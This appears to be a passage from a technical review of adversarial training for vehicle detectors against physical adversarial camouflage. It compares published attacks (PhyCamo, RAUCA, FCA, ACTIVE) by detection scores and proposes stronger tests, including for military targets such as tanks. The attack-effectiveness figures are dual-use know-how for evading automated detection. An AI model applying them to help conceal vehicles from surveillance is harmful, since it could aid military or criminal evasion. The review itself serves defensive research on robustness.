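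Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that adversarial training with PhyCamo can make detectors more robust. They list this as the last of their six research questions but leave the experiment to an online supplement. The paper itself gives no scores from before or after the retraining. It also doesn't name the retrained detectors or report the number of camouflaged images, the accuracy on clean images or the training procedure, and it doesn't mention whether anyone optimized new paint against the retrained detectors. As published, the claim is weak evidence that training on rendered camouflage works, and it doesn't show how well.

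The paper's most important omission is an attack on the retrained detectors, and its main results show why. The table gives the AP of an ordinary YOLOv5, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, against PhyCamo paint that Zhang and colleagues optimized on different detectors.

| Paint optimized on | AP of YOLOv5 |
|---|---|
| No detector (ordinary paint) | 83.3 |
| RetinaNet | 63.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.5 |
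| YOLOv3 | 15.3 |
| YOLOv5 itself | 2.4 |

None of these detectors has any defense, yet YOLOv5 scores 55 points higher against paint made for Faster R-CNN than against paint made for YOLOv5, because the two networks differ. Retraining also changes a network, so a score of 58 against the old paint wouldn't by itself show that a retrained YOLOv5 had learned to resist camouflage.

If the training images for PhyCamo came from the renderer that FCA used, the detector may also have partly learned to resist effects that exist only in that renderer. Zhang and colleagues optimized all the competing attacks with it, leaving out ACTIVE's learned lighting, to compare loss functions fairly. Suryanto and colleagues had found that FCA's paint hid a car in the attack's own images but not in Unreal Engine 4. PhyCamo's paint does work outside the renderer, though. Printed on a 1:64 model of an Audi, it had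 an attack success rate of 75.2% on YOLOv3, compared with 52.5% for the version of ACTIVE in this test.

### Advice without a test

*RAUCA* recommends training on rendered camouflage in its impact statement, a short section on possible misuse, but doesn't test it. Its experiments attack six standard detectors trained on MS-COCO, and the extended paper by Zhou and colleagues uses the same six. The impact statement also suggests using the camouflage to test detectors before deployment, which is easier and needs no retraining.

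*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also presents its clothing patterns as a tool for hardening detectors, but tests them only as an attack. So several papers recommend training on rendered camouflage and one claims success, but none reports a vehicle detector's score before and after such training.

### Learning the patterns instead of the vehicle

If a retrained detector is tested on the same camouflage textures it was trained on, it may do much better only because it has learned those patterns. A bold pattern that appears only on cars is a very reliable sign of a car, and a detector can learn it as easily as the shape of a wheel.

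Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) write in the supplement to *Adversarial Pixel Masking* that their defense, which removes suspicious pixels, can protect against most physical attacks provided that training already took them into account. They add that replaying every known attack could slow training considerably. A developer with a fixed library of attacks must also trade coverage against training time, and can't include attacks that don't exist yet.

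The obvious check is to keep one attack method out of the training. It should be a strong one. In simulator tests in *RAUCA*, YOLOv3's AP was 70.0 for the ordinary car and 62.3 for a car with a random texture. The adversarial textures gave the following results:

| Texture | AP of YOLOv3 |
|---|---|
| DAS | 63.8 |
| FCA | 55.5 |
| DTA | 50.7 |
| ACTIVE | 43.9 |
| RAUCA | 30.4 |

DAS degraded detection less than random paint did, partly because it covers only some of the panels. Training on a library of DAS and FCA would mostly teach a detector to tolerate unfamiliar paint. A better experiment would train on the first four textures and test on RAUCA. All five textures already exist.

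Recoloring a small library of patterns to enlarge it probably wouldn't help much. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, replacing an optimized pattern's colors with those of another camouflage palette, while keeping its shapes, removed most of its effect. Recolored copies would therefore show the detector mostly harmless patterns. An attacker who wants different colors can rerun the optimization, so the developer has to rerun it too.

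Some camouflage also looks nothing like the usual bold, colorful textures. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* presents a method that makes vehicles resemble their surroundings, such as fields, trees or roofs. On aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand, it lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 98.3 to 22.9. Two patch attacks in the same test lowered it only to 89.2 and 96.5. The comparison favors the camouflage because the method designed it separately for each photograph, while each patch attack used one patch for all of them. Still, a detector that had learned to recognize bold, colorful textures would have had few training examples of cars that blend into their surroundings.

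### New vehicles and new shapes

A detector could also learn how camouflage looks on the few vehicles in its training set. Attackers can switch vehicles fairly easily. Zhou and colleagues adapted their attack to a Nissan Patrol and lowered the average AP of six detectors from 62.2 to 18.8. For a small Audi, AP fell from 70.1 to 11.1. A defender therefore has to test on vehicles absent from the camouflaged training images, with paint optimized for those vehicles.

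The objective above also holds the vehicle's shape fixed. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) found that changing both the shape and texture of vehicles fooled detectors better than changing either alone. Attaching panels to a tank or hanging a net over it changes its outline, which training on painted meshes doesn't cover. The developer could let the inner attack change the mesh, but would then need limits that keep the result buildable.

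### Getting used to rendered images

If all the test images are renders, a detector could do well even on unseen paint and unseen vehicles without having learned to resist camouflage. In their 2022 survey, Wang and colleagues describe an argument that detectors do badly on camouflaged cars in simulators partly because they never trained on simulated images. Training on rendered camouflage would remove this handicap, whatever paint was used.

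To measure this effect, the developer can train another detector on the same renders with ordinary and random paint. In a hypothetical test against adversarial paint, an ordinary detector might have an AP of 20, the one trained on renders with harmless paint 45, and the one trained on camouflaged renders 60. Only 15 of the 40 points gained would then come from training on adversarial textures. The attacker should optimize new paint against each of the three detectors.

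A test on photographs would also help, and it doesn't require a full-size vehicle. On printed 1:12 scale models, Zhou and colleagues lowered the average AP of six detectors from 92.4 to 44.8, a drop large enough to test whether training recovers any of the loss.

### Paint that leaves too little to detect

The inner attack can also become too strong for the detector to learn from, which seems to have happened with Li and colleagues' largest patches. Painting the whole vehicle could make this problem much worse.

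If a car's texture matches the road closely enough, an image of the car from above is almost the same as an image of the empty road, but it is labelled as containing a car, so no detector can be right about both. If half of these nearly identical images contain a car, the best a detector can do is output a confidence of about 0.5 for all of them, so it will either miss the cars or report cars on empty roads. Training on many such images could make the detector worse on ordinary images.

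Keeping the average over views inside the maximization helps because one coat of paint can't match asphalt, grass and snow at once. Most of the training images will therefore still contain something the detector can learn from.

The developer can also limit the set of allowed textures $\mathcal{T}$. To make attacks practical in the real world, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues lowered the resolution of the texture, restricted the painted area and narrowed the range of colors. The inner attack could use the same limits, for example by leaving the windows, wheels and lights unpainted, as most attackers do anyway. But an attacker who ignores any of these limits uses paint that the detector wasn't trained on. If a developer allows only four shades of green and brown, the detector may still fail on a car painted in orange and blue.

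None of these limits guarantees that the detector stays accurate on normal scenes. A developer would have to measure AP on ordinary vehicles and count false alarms in images without vehicles, because a detector that has learned to find cars from very little visual evidence may also report cars that aren't there.

### From renders to photographs

Renders can be poor preparation for real photographs even without adversarial paint. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection*, made 5,996 images in Unreal Engine, with tanks, other vehicles, artillery, drones, helicopters and soldiers. They also collected 774 real photographs from the web, 600 for training and 174 for testing. A detector trained and tested on the rendered images had an mAP of 99.2. On the real photographs, the results were very different:

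| Training | mAP, all six classes | AP, tanks | AP, other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renders only | 5.8 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Renders, and photographs without boxes | 40.4 | 47.3 | 38.0 |
| Photographs only | 46.2 | 51.1 | 48.5 |
| Renders, then photographs | 51.5 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

All rows use Faster R-CNN or a detector based on it. For the photographs without boxes, the developer lists only the object classes in each image, which is much less work than drawing boxes. Methods that used the photographs without any labels scored between 4.3 and 4.6, slightly worse than training on renders alone.

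At the more lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, training on renders alone gave 15.3, photographs alone gave 80.4, and both together gave 80.1. The benefit of adding renders to photographs disappears at this threshold, so the renders seem to have helped the detector place its boxes more precisely rather than find more objects.

The gap has other causes besides unrealistic rendering. The photographs came from a separate web collection for each class, with unusual angles and objects in all parts of the frame, and the vehicle types may also differ. But a developer who trains on rendered camouflage would face the same problems, as well as unusual paint. A high score on camouflaged renders would therefore be very weak evidence of performance on photographs.

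The last row suggests mixing renders with real photographs, which most developers would do anyway. The order could affect robustness. Jeong and colleagues trained on renders first and then on photographs. If the photographs show only ordinary vehicles, this second phase might undo some of the resistance to camouflage, just as Bayer and colleagues' detectors lost resistance to patches that had dropped out of the training set. Using both kinds of image until the end of training would be safer.

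More realistic renders should narrow the gap, as they did for the attack by Liu and colleagues. Defenders could use the same software to make their training images.

### Too few images of military vehicles

Armed forces have a particular reason to use renders because public photographs of their targets are scarce. Jeong and colleagues had only 135 labeled tanks for training and 40 for testing. Missing one more of the 40 test tanks lowers recall by 2.5 percentage points, so a test on these photographs couldn't detect a small gain in robustness. A larger collection, ARTD, contains 11,536 images of armored vehicles, but some come from video games, and Jeong and colleagues list it as unavailable to the public.

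Digital models of military vehicles are easier to get. The researchers bought theirs or downloaded them for free, including a T-72 tank, a Stryker armored vehicle and the M923 truck that Dimitriu and colleagues attacked with TACO. They had trouble finding suitable artillery models, and the detector scored 0.3 on that class after training on renders alone. They also removed images in which the objects were extremely small, which makes sense for a general dataset but leaves out the long-range views that matter for reconnaissance.

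Editing real photographs could supply camouflaged training images without a 3D model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* trains an image-editing network against a detector, and the trained network then takes about 7 seconds per image. At that speed, one graphics card could repaint all 6,011 aerial training photographs in about 12 hours. The adversarial part of the network's training on those photographs took 12,000 to 15,000 rounds of four images each. That total of 48,000 to 60,000 images is about as many as Liang and colleagues used for one texture, though each round takes more computation because it also runs the image generator. Once trained, the network can produce a different camouflage for every photograph.

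The camera, background and vehicle in these images are real, which avoids much of the problem with renders. However, like other edited images, they may show paint that no real vehicle could have from every side. The method also repaints each car to match its surroundings, and some of the repainted cars may be too well hidden for a detector to learn from. The paper tests defenses that process the image before detection, but it does not test retraining.

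### Faint noise as the cheaper alternative

PBCAT prepares a detector for changes across a vehicle's whole surface in a much simpler way, by adding faint noise to the entire image during patch training. The table compares this with full adversarial training on rendered camouflage.

| | Patches and faint noise | Rendered camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Renders mixed with photographs |
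| Vehicles covered | All those with labels in the photographs | Those with a 3D model |
| Changes to the surface | Strong in a small area, up to 4 brightness levels elsewhere | Strong over most of the body |
| Extra computation | Small, because the attack and the weights share gradients | About ten times ordinary training in the example above |
| Published results against unseen whole-surface patterns | Clothing, with adaptive attacks | None |

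Noise has the better evidence so far, from Li and colleagues' clothing tests. Rendered-camouflage training has no comparable result for any object.

Adversarial noise takes hundreds of times less computation to produce than a finished camouflage texture, partly because it is so much weaker. Black paint on a white door can change each pixel by fifty times the noise limit. Training on rendered camouflage exposes the detector to changes of that size, over the area that real paint would cover. This should prepare the detector better than noise does if it can learn from such images and if what it learns carries over to photographs, but there is little evidence yet for either condition.

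Developers could add faint noise to camouflaged renders with little extra computation, since the backward pass that improves the texture also provides the gradient for the noise. Li and colleagues' square patches helped only after they added noise. Camouflaged renders might benefit in the same way, but developers would need to test the combination against noise alone, using the same detector, the same amount of computation and new paint optimized against each version.
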